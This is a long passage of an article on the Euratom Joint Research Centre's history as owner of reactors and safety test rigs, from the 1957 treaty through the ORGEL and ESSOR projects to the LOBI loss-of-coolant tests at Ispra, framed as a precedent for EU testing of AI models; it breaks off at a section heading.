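# The Euratom Joint Research Centre as owner of nuclear test facilities, and what its record means for AI testing by the European Union

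## Euratom, its Joint Research Centre and how nuclear safety testing works

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is the organisation through which the member states of the European Union cooperate on civil nuclear energy. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has held reactors and safety test rigs since about 1960. That record is relevant as the EU decides whether a supranational body should hold its own facilities for testing artificial intelligence (AI) models or leave the testing to companies, national institutes and contractors.

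Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It can also run its own evaluations, as Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The Commission wants a standing EU capacity for evaluating models, which it expects to be working in 2027, according to its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the same plan, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. The JRC has already written a paper on how much testing is enough, which it announced in *New paper in Science* (2026). Its partner on the paper was the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose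 models. Comparing nuclear and AI testing therefore partly means comparing two jobs of one institution, though the jobs differ a good deal. Judging the precedent takes some knowledge of how nuclear safety testing works.

### Euratom and the institutions that run it

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome in 1957. Euratom is still legally separate from the EU, but the same institutions run both. The Commission proposes and carries out research programmes, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments meet, decides whether they go ahead.

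Euratom began as a body to promote the nuclear industry. Article 1 of the European Union's *Consolidated Version of the Treaty Establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives it the task of creating the conditions for the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Its duties under Article 2 include research, uniform standards to protect workers and the public from radiation, the supply of ores and fuel, and safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use.

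The Commission's job in research is to support the member states' work and complement it with a Euratom programme. Article 8 obliged the Commission to establish a Joint Nuclear Research Centre for that purpose and allowed it to spread the centre over several sites. Under Article 6, the Commission may make installations available to member states, companies or individuals, free or for payment. Funding is harder to obtain, because Article 7 requires the Council to agree research programmes unanimously and limits each programme to five years. A reactor can run for half a century, so its owner has to return to the governments many times, and a single vote against can block the programme each time.

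The JRC is the centre that Article 8 called for. It is a department of the Commission, and the "nuclear" dropped out of its name in 1971, when it took up environmental and other research. Of its six present sites, the headquarters in Brussels and the site in Seville have no part in the nuclear story. The other four date from agreements that the Commission signed with the host countries in the early 1960s, as the Joint Research Centre's *Nuclear decommissioning waste management programme* records:

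- Ispra, in northern Italy, had the JRC's own research reactors and accident test rigs; its nuclear staff now work on safeguards and nuclear security, and on dismantling what remains.
- Petten, on the Dutch coast, has the High Flux Reactor, a 45-megawatt research reactor, and laboratories that study how reactor materials crack, creep and corrode.
- Karlsruhe, in Germany, specialises in nuclear fuel and in the actinides, the family of heavy elements that includes uranium and plutonium.
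- Geel, in Belgium, measures how neutrons react with different atoms and produces certified reference materials, against which other laboratories check their instruments.

The fullest public inventory of these facilities, by Esteban Gran (2015) in *Research Infrastructure*, lists more than twenty laboratories and machines. Only one, at Petten, is a reactor. The rest are mostly for measuring, handling and training. At Ispra's PERLA laboratory, for example, inspectors from the Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency learn to measure nuclear material without opening its container.

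### Owner, operator, licence holder, regulator and support organisation

Nuclear law and practice separate several roles, including those of owner and operator. The operator runs the installation from day to day, with its own staff in the control room. At Petten, the JRC owns the High Flux Reactor, and the Dutch Nuclear Research and consultancy Group (NRG) operates it.

A reactor's licence holder is responsible for its safety, and may not be its owner or operator. The Council of the European Union set the EU-wide rules in *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), which it amended in 2014. (A directive is a law that sets a result and leaves member states to achieve it through their own laws.) The directive defines the licence holder as the person or organisation with overall responsibility for a nuclear installation as specified in a licence. The holder cannot delegate this responsibility,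 which covers contractors' work wherever it might affect safety. An owner without the licence can therefore fund a reactor for decades without ever having to prove it safe.

The licence holder must prove to the regulator that the installation meets national requirements. Each member state must maintain a regulator with the powers to inspect an installation, demand this evidence, and propose or carry out enforcement. National law must also provide for stopping an installation or withdrawing its licence. Member states are responsible for licensing, and the directive defines a licence as a legal document granted "under the jurisdiction of a Member State". The directive covers any civilian installation that needs a licence, including research reactors, and has no exception for one that an EU institution owns. A national authority therefore supervises any nuclear installation that the JRC runs.

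Besides national pride, one reason to keep this arrangement is that the directive requires a regulator to be functionally separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Euratom would have trouble meeting that condition because it was founded to help nuclear industries grow and it owns reactors.

A regulator seldom has all the expertise it needs in house, and the directive allows it to use outside scientific and technical help. In many countries, much of this help comes from a technical support organisation, a body of experts that analyses safety questions for the regulator. It might repeat a licence holder's accident calculation with a different computer program and report where the results differ. The regulator still makes the decision. The JRC does similar work, and its *60 years of JRC Nuclear Safety and Security* lists both the national safety authorities and ETSON, the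 European network of support organisations, among the JRC's partners.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

Applicants for a nuclear licence must submit a demonstration of safety, in as much detail as the hazard requires. Engineers often call this file the safety case. For a power reactor, much of it is about heat.

In the core of a reactor, heavy atoms split and release heat, which flowing water carries away in the usual designs. Shutting the reactor down stops the splitting almost at once, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing heat as they decay. Immediately after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 7% of the power at which the reactor was running, according to *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces 70, about as much as 35,000 electric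 kettles. The figure falls to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day, then declines slowly enough to matter for months.

The handbook has a formula for rough estimates:

Q = Q₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here Q₀ is the decay heat at the moment of shutdown, t is the time since then, and h is a single half-life used for the whole core. One of the handbook's exercises uses a half-life of one hour. With that value, the 1,000-megawatt reactor would produce only about 4 watts of decay heat after a day, but by the handbook's own percentages the true figure is nearer 10 megawatts. The formula goes wrong because a core contains hundreds of radioactive species, some of which decay in seconds and others over years, so one half-life can fit only a limited stretch of time. This is harmless in a classroom exercise, but in a safety case an error of that kind would leave the core without cooling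 when it still needed a great deal.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a reactor loses the water that cools its core. The standard example is a large pipe breaking, but a valve that sticks open can have the same effect. This happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where decay heat then melted part of the core. Power reactors have emergency systems that inject cold water, but it is hard to work out whether enough of it will reach the fuel in time. The water in a pressurised reactor is far hotter than its normal boiling point, so when the pressure drops, much of it boils violently, and the rising steam can hold back the emergency water on its way down.

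### Computer codes and scaled accidents

The obvious way to find out would be to break a pipe on a working power plant and watch. Nobody can do that, and a full-size replica with the same pressure and power is impractical, as Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues explain in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling* (2023). Safety analysts rely on system codes instead. A system code is a computer program that predicts pressures, temperatures and flows throughout a reactor during an accident. An analyst specifies, say, a break of a certain size in a certain pipe, and the program calculates what happens in the cooling system from one moment to the next, including how hot the metal cladding around the fuel becomes. (The JRC's own TRANSURANUS code has a narrower job: it analyses a single fuel rod.)

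The regulator compares the prediction with a limit. Suppose the limit for the cladding is 1,200°C, the code predicts a peak of 1,000°C, and the analysts put the uncertainty at 150 degrees either way. The margin is then 50 degrees. If the uncertainty were 250 degrees, the same prediction would leave no margin. Much of the value of an experiment comes from showing how far a code's predictions can be trusted.

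Analysts check a code by comparing its calculations with measured test results. Some test rigs isolate one component or one process, such as the flow of steam and water through a particular channel. An integral test facility is a scaled model of a reactor's whole cooling system, usually with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, in which engineers can stage an accident from beginning to end. One example is PKL in Germany, which the Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), a body within the OECD, describes as a full-height model of the entire cooling system of a pressurised water reactor. A reactor manufacturer operated PKL, and since 2001 its tests have continued as an international project under the agency, with the stated aim of preserving skills and infrastructure. Countries can evidently cooperate on a test facility without handing it over to a supranational body.

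The difficulty with any such model is scale. A pipe with a tenth of the diameter but the same length has ten times as much wall for each litre of water inside, so the water gains or loses heat through the metal much faster. Correcting for this distorts something else. Mascari and colleagues regard some distortion as inevitable. Designers try to get the most important processes right and accept errors in the rest, but which process matters most changes as the accident unfolds, and specialists still disagree about how much distortion is acceptable.

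The codes partly solve this problem. Analysts have compared their predictions with experiments of different sizes, and their accuracy does not seem to depend on the size of the rig. This gives some reason, though no guarantee, to trust them for a full plant. Tests of emergency cooling water flowing against steam showed that the flow pattern can change in larger vessels in ways that extrapolation from small ones would not have revealed. Scaling works as long as the physics stays the same, and only larger experiments can settle whether it does. This is the main argument for large, expensive rigs, and the reason a small country or company might want to share one.

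### Ageing materials ahead of time

A safety case covers wear as well as accidents. Some reactor parts are close to irreplaceable, above all the thick steel vessel around the core. Neutrons escaping from the core strike the steel, knock atoms out of position and make it more brittle over the years. The neutron flux is the number of neutrons passing through a given area each second, and the accumulated dose is the total number that have passed through that area since exposure began.

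Plant operators need to know what forty years of neutrons will do to steel before the forty years are up. A materials-testing reactor makes this possible by exposing samples faster. It is a research reactor with a strong neutron flux and places in and around the core where staff can insert samples. If the flux in one of those places is twenty times that at the wall of a power reactor's vessel, a sample receives forty years' dose in two. As with scaled models, the results may not carry over exactly, because steel that takes its dose quickly may not change in quite the same way as steel that takes it slowly. Researchers therefore have to check one against the other.

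The High Flux Reactor at Petten is of this type. Esteban Gran describes it as one of the most powerful in the world, and it also produces isotopes for hospitals. In 2015 it had two experiments on fuel and one on vessel steel under way. Samples come out too radioactive to handle directly, so staff examine them by remote control in heavily shielded rooms called hot cells, of which the JRC has 24 at Karlsruhe. The Karlsruhe site also makes fuel samples for irradiation elsewhere, so a sample can be made in a glove box there, spend months or years in a reactor, and return to a hot cell for examination.

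## How Euratom came to hold reactors, 1957 to 1973

Euratom acquired most of its sites in its first few years. It built some laboratories itself, but it got its first reactors by taking over projects that the Italian and Dutch governments had already begun.

### The order to set up a centre

Article 8 required the Commission to set up the centre after consulting the Scientific and Technical Committee, a panel of twenty experts from the six countries. The centre had to carry out research programmes, ensure uniform nuclear terminology and a standard system of measurements, and set up a central bureau for nuclear measurements.

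The article does not mention reactors, but the governments agreed to pay for them in an annex to the treaty, before anyone had chosen a site for one. The annex outlined a first five-year research programme worth 215 million units of account (one unit was worth one US dollar). *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists 66 million of this for the centre's laboratories and equipment, 60 million for prototype reactors and 34.4 million for a high-flux reactor.

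Euratom's six founding countries pooled their nuclear research partly to depend less on oil, after the Suez war of 1956 blocked the canal and interrupted Europe's supply. None of the six had a solid nuclear industry at the time (Gerlini, 2024, *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land*), and most could not afford the research alone. CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, had meanwhile shown that international teams could do nuclear research well. The French journalist Gérard still cited it as an example a decade later, in *The European nuclear research crisis* (1969).

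### Looking for a centre to take over

Until 1967 Euratom had a Commission of its own. In April 1958 its head of research, the French chemist Jules Guéron, set out the options of building a centre on an empty site or taking over a national one. He came to favour a takeover, which he called "European naturalization", because it would save years of construction and make better use of scarce technical staff. The host country would gain prestige and a larger centre than it could fund alone.

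Gerlini reconstructs the search from the Commission's archives and former staff's recollections. Guéron ruled out Saclay, near Paris, which was too big for Euratom's budget and had close ties to the French nuclear weapons programme. He saw no technical objection to Mol in Belgium, Grenoble in France or Karlsruhe in West Germany. In July the Commission agreed to consider a takeover first.

The Belgian commissioner Paul de Groote then proposed that the site should have firm ground, plenty of cooling water, a high-voltage power supply and room to grow. It should be away from densely populated areas, with favourable winds, but near an airport, universities and industry. De Groote also wanted a centre "populated by happy people, living comfortably", preferably among forests, lakes or mountains and within reach of a city with theatres and concerts.

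Politics counted for more than the list. Guéron negotiated separately with France over Grenoble, but Charles de Gaulle, who disliked supranational bodies, returned to power in June 1958, and the French atomic energy commission later broke off the talks. The German authorities declined to hand over Karlsruhe because they were already having trouble making it a German centre. Belgium cared most about hosting the Communities' headquarters. That left Ispra, on Lake Maggiore, which the Italian commissioner Enrico Medi had proposed. Guéron described the choice as "faute de mieux", for want of anything better. The Scientific and Technical Committee approved it on 28 April 1959, with strong support from the French member who had ended the Grenoble talks.

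Ispra was near a lake and mountains, but its ground was marshy, so the builders of its reactor had to drive piles. One leading Italian scientist said he would rather leave the profession than be exiled there. The reactor, Ispra-1, was an American design that Italy had ordered in 1956 from the American Car and Foundry Company. Its power was 5 megawatts, according to *Ispra-1 reactor*, a page by Sogin, the Italian state company that dismantles nuclear sites. Italy's president had only just inaugurated the centre when the newspapers learned that the government was about to give it away, and most of them opposed this.

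### What Italy and the Netherlands gave and kept

Italy and Euratom signed the agreement on 22 July 1959. The bill that the Italian government sent to parliament, Senato della Repubblica's *Approvazione ed esecuzione dell'Accordo fra il Governo italiano e la Commissione europea* (1960), sets out the terms. Italy let Euratom use the centre and about 160 hectares of land for 99 years, at a rent of one unit of account a year. It also promised to finish the buildings and provide housing for the staff. Italy contributed 15 million units, including 6 million already spent. Euratom committed 40 million up to the end of 1962, including 16 million for running costs.

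The government told parliament that Italy had to pay 23% of Euratom's research budget wherever the money was spent, so it might as well be spent in Lombardy. It also insisted that Italy was acquiring a European centre and had not ceded a national one.

Italy kept much of its control over the Ispra-1 reactor during the changeover. Euratom would take over management of the centre on the 181st day after the agreement came into force, but Italian staff would run the reactor for another two years. A joint committee, with three members from each side, would plan the reactor's experiments for at least four years, and Italian experiments would have priority. Consistent with these terms, Euratom formally took over the centre on 1 March 1961 and the reactor on 1 March 1963.

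Safety supervision was weaker than a nuclear regulator would accept today. The Italian government could ask what precautions the centre was taking and send officials to check them, but only officials the Commission had accepted. If more precautions were needed, the Commission would adopt them in agreement with the Italian authorities. Italian police could enter the site only at the Commission's request or with its consent. Disputes over the agreement went to the Communities' Court of Justice.

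Euratom's staff found few chairs when they arrived, because some of the departing Italians had taken the furniture. Italy had promised 400 flats by May 1961 and 1,500 by the end of the year, but it fell so far short that the management booked about 100 rooms in a hotel in Varese. Even so, the centre had 960 employees by the end of 1961, more than the 800 planned.

At Petten, the Netherlands handed over a single large, modern test reactor, the High Flux Reactor. Reactor Centrum Nederland, the national nuclear research organisation, was building it and agreed to transfer it to Euratom after completing and testing it. The two sides signed the agreement on 25 July 1961, and it came into force on 30 October 1962, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the European Atomic Energy Community*. Euratom took over the reactor that November, also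 for 99 years. The Dutch kept their national centre next door, and Euratom depended on its staff to run the reactor. A descendant of that organisation still operates it.

### ORGEL, a reactor design for the Community

Once Euratom owned laboratories, it had to decide what they should work on. It chose ORGEL, a design for a power station that would belong to the Community as a whole. The name comes from the French for "organic" and "heavy water".

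A reactor works better if something slows its neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Ordinary water does this but also absorbs many neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched to contain more than the natural share of the uranium that splits easily. In the 1950s, using enriched fuel meant depending on American enrichment plants. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a reactor can run on natural uranium.

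Heavy water is a troublesome coolant, though, because it must be under high pressure to get hot enough for generating electricity, and leaks are a problem. ORGEL's designers therefore used it only to slow the neutrons, and carried the heat away with an oily organic coolant that stays liquid at about 400°C under less than 20 atmospheres. They hoped to build much of the plant from cheap materials, with techniques from the oil industry. But the coolant they chose was solid at room temperature, so the pipes had to be heated before the reactor could start.

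The fullest account of the project is *The ORGEL Project*, by its director and deputy director, Leny and Orlowski (1971). They were defending ten years of their own work, but they are frank about how Euratom chose the design. France was already developing a heavy-water reactor that used carbon dioxide as its coolant, and Siemens was developing another for the West German government. Euratom tried and failed to unite the countries behind a single version, then picked one that neither France nor Germany was pursuing. France approved. German industry objected that a publicly funded institution had no right to develop power reactors, and the German government, reserved at first, came to oppose the project over the years.

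ORGEL also had to provide work for Ispra. According to a contemporary account in the CVCE archive of European integration, a single well-defined topic was probably indispensable for holding "a very mixed group" together. Leny and Orlowski thought that using ORGEL for this purpose harmed the reactor project. A project meant to develop a reactor quickly would have used the best laboratories anywhere in the Community, but ORGEL had to wait for new ones at Ispra, some of which preferred more general research.

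Their example is ECO, a small reactor at Ispra for studying how neutrons behave in heavy water. The project could have bought most of the necessary measurements from reactors elsewhere, but Euratom built its own anyway and gave it more elaborate equipment to justify the expense. The contractor was due to finish in 22.5 months. After 40, the Commission took over the unfinished reactor and completed it. By then France was building a comparable machine, and the hope of concentrating such research in one place had gone.

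### ESSOR and the lost years

The larger machine was ESSOR, short for "ORGEL test". The designers needed to irradiate complete fuel channels, the long tubes in which coolant would flow past the fuel, and no existing reactor in the Community was suitable. Only the Belgian BR-2 reactor at Mol had wide enough holes, but their useful zone was less than half a metre high. ESSOR was to be a 45-megawatt reactor for testing full-size channels, each with its own coolant circuit. It would also have a storage pond and two laboratories for highly radioactive parts.

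The Commission decided to build ESSOR in October 1962, 29 months after the project's managers first urged it to develop irradiation equipment as fast as possible. Part of the delay came from comparing ESSOR with rival schemes, and part from inviting firms to bid and then asking them to regroup into multinational consortia. After the decision, the Commission needed another eight months to divide up the contracts for the control system.

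The budget rules made things worse. Euratom's second five-year programme, for 1963 to 1967, initially had a budget of 415 million units. To keep Euratom from spending the money too quickly, the Council's budget experts wanted each annual budget to stay close to a fifth of the total, and they gradually extended this rule to every heading. Most orders for a construction project have to be placed soon after the decision to build, so lawyers and accountants had to devise a system of partial commitments to get round the rule.

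From 1961 governments also expected a "fair return", meaning that each country's firms and laboratories should receive contracts worth as much as the country had paid in. Euratom applied this principle within each project as well as across the whole budget. Awarding contracts became so slow that the project's outside research dwindled and eventually stopped.

ESSOR started its first chain reaction on 19 March 1967, within 20 days of the date its planners had set in 1962. But the governments capped Euratom's staff that year, just as ESSOR needed operators, and the reactor did not reach full power until 19 June 1969. Eleven days later Euratom abandoned ORGEL. The only test circuit in use at full power was for Cirene, an Italian design cooled by boiling water. Leny and Orlowski estimate that various kinds of resistance had delayed ESSOR by at least three years.

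They estimate that the whole project cost about 150 million units of account and took 4,000 person-years of Commission staff time. At its peak in 1965 and 1966, it employed a little over 400 people, 35% of the staff at Ispra. They also estimate that Britain spent about twice as much on its advanced gas-cooled reactor, though such totals do not all cover the same things.

### A reactor without a customer

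ORGEL had one good chance of a strong partner. In July 1964 the US Atomic Energy Commission started a project on the same kind of reactor, and in September its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, came to Brussels and offered to cooperate. Seaborg acknowledged that the Europeans were ahead. Euratom took five months to send even a provisional reply. The Euratom Commission put a draft agreement to the member states in May 1965, and they were still arguing over its content when the Americans cancelled their project in March 1967.

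Meanwhile, European governments were backing designs of their own. Italy had decided to build a small Cirene reactor and lost interest in ORGEL. Belgium declared that it had no interest in heavy-water reactors. The Germans thought ORGEL would be more credible with industrial support, so the Commission paid for a competition to design a prototype. The only entrant, a consortium of firms from several member states, delivered a design for a 250-megawatt plant at the end of 1968.

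The price of the plant was fair for a prototype, but the fuel was too expensive. Fuel would become cheaper only if a production line supplied several reactors, so anyone who ordered the first ORGEL station would have been betting that more would be built. Electricity companies had no reason to take that bet. By October 1969 the world had 82,000 megawatts of light-water reactors in operation, under construction or on order. These reactors use ordinary water and enriched fuel, and American firms had led their development. ORGEL was by then one of six versions of the heavy-water reactor competing for the remaining market.

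### The end of the common programme

The dispute over ORGEL was part of a larger one over Euratom's budget. Research programmes needed unanimous approval, and from 1965 the six governments differed seriously over what should follow the second programme. Three years running, the budget talks lasted so long that Euratom had to begin the year on provisional monthly instalments. When the second programme expired at the end of 1967, the Council could agree only on a one-year budget.

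In November 1968 the French research minister, Robert Galley, listed the activities that France would still support, including ORGEL, plutonium research and nuclear measurements. He said they would need only 35% to 40% of the research centres' existing staff. On the night of 20 December the ministers agreed on a stopgap for 1969. Euratom would have 120 million francs for a joint programme and another 120 million for a supplementary programme that every member state except France would pay for.

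The two programmes came to about 48 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time. Yet according to the Commission's White Paper, as reported in *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (Communauté européenne, 1968), the six countries were spending about 800 million dollars of public money a year on civil nuclear research, a larger share of their economies than the United States spent. Euratom's share would be about 6%. The governments evidently still believed in nuclear research but preferred to do most of it in national programmes.

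Gérard, writing a few weeks after the compromise, blamed national rivalry. Public bodies and companies often bought from their own country, and others allied with the American manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse, which split the European market between them. The Community had no common energy policy to give nuclear power a place. In November 1968 Germany and the Netherlands agreed with Britain, then outside the Community, to develop uranium enrichment by centrifuge, while groups in France and Italy were considering plants that used another method. A more recent business history paper, *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, starts from the related assumption that the member states' industries were too unequal for a common reactor.

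French officials blamed Euratom, which they thought had taken on too much and used its money badly. The record is mixed, since ECO ran very late but ESSOR met its first target date almost to the week. Leny and Orlowski acknowledge the delays but attribute most of them to the governments and the budget procedure. They conclude that Article 7, which requires unanimous agreement on five-year programmes, is "highly likely" to halt a large technical project.

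A third explanation is that Euratom had set out to develop a reactor before anyone wanted to buy it. This seems the most convincing explanation for ORGEL itself, because the American project also ended, despite having one government behind it, no rule of fair return and excellent technical results. Its budget was cut, and the boom in light-water reactors drew away the engineers it needed. A faster Euratom might well have finished a prototype that nobody would copy. Gérard's account better explains why governments underfunded the common programme while paying generously for their own, which weak demand for one design cannot explain.

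### What remained in 1973

The Council missed its own deadline of July 1969 for adopting a new multi-year programme, and 1970 was another year of transitional budgets. In 1971 the High Flux Reactor moved from the common budget to a supplementary programme, which only the states that wanted the reactor had to fund. The arrangement has lasted, and EU Monitor lists the Netherlands and France as the only contributors for 2020 to 2023. It protected the reactor from a veto by governments that had no use for it, but made the reactor dependent on a few contributors.

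Also in 1971, the Commission opened the centre to non-nuclear research and concentrated more of its nuclear work on safety and safeguards. Some of the new subjects had little to do with reactors. The December issue of Euro-spectra (1971), the Community's science review, described a coil that Ispra's electronics division had developed with an orthopaedic clinic in Frankfurt. Surgeons could implant it in an amputee's muscle to pick up the signals for controlling an artificial limb.

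Ispra-1 stopped running in 1973. ESSOR was only a few years old and had lost the project it was built for, though the JRC would later plan to use it for accident tests. The same issue of the review carried an article on Ispra's research into reactor safety. The light-water reactors that had displaced ORGEL were being built across Europe, and their regulators needed to know what would happen if one lost its cooling water.

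## Loss-of-coolant tests in the LOBI loop at Ispra

LOBI, short for Loop Blowdown Investigations, was an electrically heated integral test facility at Ispra, built to produce data for checking system codes. Blowdown is the stage of a loss-of-coolant accident when hot water and steam rush out of the break. The JRC designed and built the rig and ran it from 1979 to 1991, according to Addabbo and Annunziato's *The LOBI Integral System Test Facility Experimental Programme* (2011).

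LOBI was the only high-pressure integral test facility in the European Communities in 1982, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) catalogue entry for one of its tests, *LOBI/B-R1M* (1988). Germany already had the PKL rig, but used it to study the later part of an accident, after the pressure has fallen.

### A rig with a customer

Unlike ORGEL, LOBI had a customer from the start. West Germany's research ministry sponsored the project from 1 December 1973 and hired the JRC as its contractor, according to the Commission of the European Communities' *European Community Water Reactor Safety Research Projects* (1983). The ministry wanted to know how the pipes, pumps and steam generators outside the reactor vessel affect a blowdown. The arrangement suited the JRC, whose safety programme for 1973 to 1976 relied on committees of reactor builders, electricity companies and licensing authorities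 to keep its research relevant to their problems, as CORDIS's *Research and training programme (Euratom)* records.

The plan was for 90 tests in three series, which differed in who chose the tests and who could see the results:

| Series | Tests planned | Who chose them | Who received the results | Tests run by June 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | German ministry | German ministry only | 18 |
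| A2 | 30 | German ministry, after suggestions from other member states | All member states | 3 |
| B | 30 | Member states jointly | All member states | 4 |

The JRC also ran three trial tests of small breaks, bringing the total to 28. Member states had access to 13 of them. Series A2, series B and the trials account for only ten, so Germany must have released at least three of its own. Most of the Community's governments still had no access to the data from the other 15, although the laboratory belonged to the whole Community.

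The first version of the rig, MOD1, ran from December 1979 to June 1982 and was meant for testing large breaks. By the time it started, the accident at Three Mile Island had shown that small leaks could also be dangerous. French experts revised their proposals for the shared tests in September 1979, and the three small-break trials followed in mid-1980. The JRC then rebuilt the rig as MOD2, with a new vessel, new steam generators and more ways of injecting emergency water. Problems with temperature sensors delayed the steam generators, and in January 1983 the French partners expected the work to take until about June. MOD2 ran until June 1991, and the final database held 70 experiments, according to CORDIS.

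### A power station divided by 712

LOBI was modelled on a German pressurised water reactor with an electrical output of 1,300 megawatts, which *Application of RELAP5/MOD2 to tests performed in LOBI facility* (1988) identifies as Biblis, on the Rhine. Such a reactor has four loops of pipe connected to its vessel. In each loop, hot water flows through the "hot leg" to a steam generator, where it passes through a bundle of tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. A pump then returns the cooled water to the vessel through the "cold leg".

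LOBI had two loops, one representing the plant's broken loop and the other its three intact loops combined. The larger loop carried 21 kilograms of water a second and had 24 steam generator tubes, while the smaller one carried 7 kilograms a second and had 8 tubes. The two pumps were identical, so the engineers ran them at different speeds. The pipes did not keep to this three-to-one ratio. By the NEA's figures, their inside diameters were 73 and 46 millimetres, so the larger pipe had only about 2.5 times the cross-section of the smaller one, and water moved faster in it. But the designers also wanted the pressure losses around the loops to match the plant's, and wider pipes cause less friction.

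The core had 64 metal tubes in place of nuclear fuel rods. They were as long as real rods and were heated by an electric current running through their walls. (The JRC planned to test real fuel separately, in a programme called Super-SARA.) The engineers could program the power to fall over time, as decay heat does. The water was at about 325°C and 160 times atmospheric pressure, as in a power station.

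The scale came from dividing the plant's power and volume by the same number. D'Auria and Frogheri (1999), in *RELAP5/MOD.2 Post Test Analysis and Accuracy Quantification of Lobi Test BL-34*, give the plant's heat output as 3,900 megawatts and the scaling factor as 712:

3,900 MW ÷ 712 ≈ 5.5 MW

The JRC quoted this figure for LOBI, but the NEA lists 5.3 megawatts, the power the engineers used in the tests described below. The rig's 0.6 cubic metres of water represented about 430 cubic metres in the plant, and each heated rod represented 712 fuel rods.

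Dividing power and volume by the same number keeps the timing right. The time that a core takes to boil away its water is roughly

t = m × L / P

where m is the mass of water, L is the heat needed to boil a kilogram of it and P is the power. In LOBI, m and P were both 712 times smaller, so t was the same. If the hole is also 712 times smaller, the rig loses its water through the break at the right rate too. An event that would take ten minutes at Biblis should therefore take ten minutes at Ispra.

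LOBI kept the plant's full height because gravity can keep water circulating after the pumps stop. Hot water rises from the core, and cooler, heavier water sinks from the steam generators. The driving force is proportional to the height difference between the two, so a half-height model would have only half the force.

The rig could record about 400 measurements at once, but a mixture of steam and water is difficult to measure. A group at the Technical University of Berlin used LOBI to test an amplifier for tiny temperature fluctuations. When a fluctuation passes two sensors a known distance apart, the delay gives the speed of the flow.

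### What the scaling distorted

LOBI had the plant's height but 1/712 of its volume, so its widths were smaller on average by a factor of about 27, the square root of 712, and each litre of water touched about 27 times as much wall. Heat exchange with the walls matters a good deal in a long test. An hour after shutdown, decay heat is about 2% of full power, or roughly 106 kilowatts in LOBI. A heat leak of 20 kilowatts would be trivial at full power, but by then it would remove almost a fifth of the heat. Before the small-break tests, the JRC's analysts therefore had to estimate the heat stored in the metal and the losses through pump seals and instrument fittings.

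The worst distortion was in the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap just inside the vessel wall. Emergency water has to run down this gap before it can rise through the core. The JRC tried gaps of 50 and 12 millimetres in MOD1. The wide gap held too much water and improved the flow through the core, so the core stayed cooler than it should have. The narrow gap distributed water more realistically during blowdown, but it hindered the emergency water on its way down, partly because hot walls so close together boil the incoming water and the steam pushes it back. The NEA lists both problems as shortcomings of the facility.

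LOBI alone therefore could not show whether emergency water would reach the core of a real plant after a large break. It could show whether a computer code correctly modelled the physics of LOBI, including its downcomer, and how changing one condition affected the outcome. When the break was at least as large as the pipe's cross-section, a film of steam soon formed on the rods throughout the core, insulating them so that they heated up quickly. No film formed when the break was a quarter of that size or smaller. Injecting emergency water into both the hot and the cold legs wetted the whole core again after about 70 seconds and cooled it much more efficiently than the alternatives.

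Engineers later studied the effect of scale by running corresponding small-break tests in LOBI, SPES in Italy, BETHSY in France and the larger LSTF in Japan. *Evaluation of the data base from the small break LOCA Counterpart tests* (D'Auria, 1992) collected the results of six of these tests. By then the Community had other rigs like LOBI.

### Test A2-81, a 1% break

The best-known LOBI test is A2-81, which simulated a small break in a cold leg of the MOD2 rig. The hole's area was 1% of the pipe's cross-section, so it was a tenth as wide as the pipe. The test began with the core at 5.3 megawatts and the water at 15.8 megapascals, or about 156 times atmospheric pressure.

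When such a break opens, the pressure falls quickly at first because the circuit is full of liquid, which hardly expands to fill the space left by the lost water. Water at 325°C boils once the pressure falls to about 12 megapascals. Steam then fills the space, and the pressure falls more slowly.

A small hole does not let out enough energy to bring the pressure down fast, so the steam generators have to remove heat as well. In A2-81 the engineers cooled the water on the outer side of the steam generators by 100 degrees an hour. This lowers the pressure sharply, since boiling water has a pressure of about 5.5 megapascals at 270°C and only about 0.8 at 170°C. As the outer side cooled, it drew heat from the reactor water, and the pressure there fell too.

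Lower pressure makes emergency injection easier. The reference plant has four high-pressure injection pumps, but the test counted on only two, as the NEA explains in *LOBI/A2-81, Loop for Blowdown Investigation. PWR MOD2 1% Cold-Leg Break* (1992). One of the other two was assumed to be under maintenance, and the last fed the broken loop. Safety analysts usually make pessimistic assumptions of this kind. The test also did not use the accumulators, tanks of pressurised water that empty into the reactor once its pressure drops far enough.

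Meanwhile, steam from the core has to escape. Before each pump, the pipe dips and rises again like the bend under a sink, and water in the dip can block the steam. Pressure then builds above the core and pushes the water level in the core down until the steam blows through the bend and the level recovers. In LOBI these bends were 2.1 and 2.5 metres deep, and the heated part of the rods was less than 4 metres long, so when the bends cleared could matter a great deal to the core.

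As long as water covers the rods, their surface stays slightly hotter than the boiling point and cools as the pressure falls. If the water level drops too far, the exposed metal heats up. The NEA's catalogue entry for A2-81 does not include the measured pressures and rod temperatures, which the NEA supplies as a data package. In another LOBI test, BL-34, which simulated a two-inch hole in the plant, the engineers left out high-pressure injection, and the core dried out before the low-pressure pumps came on.

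The obvious comparison for A2-81 is A1-82, a test in the German series that was identical except that the emergency water went into the hot leg.

### Predicting a test without seeing the result

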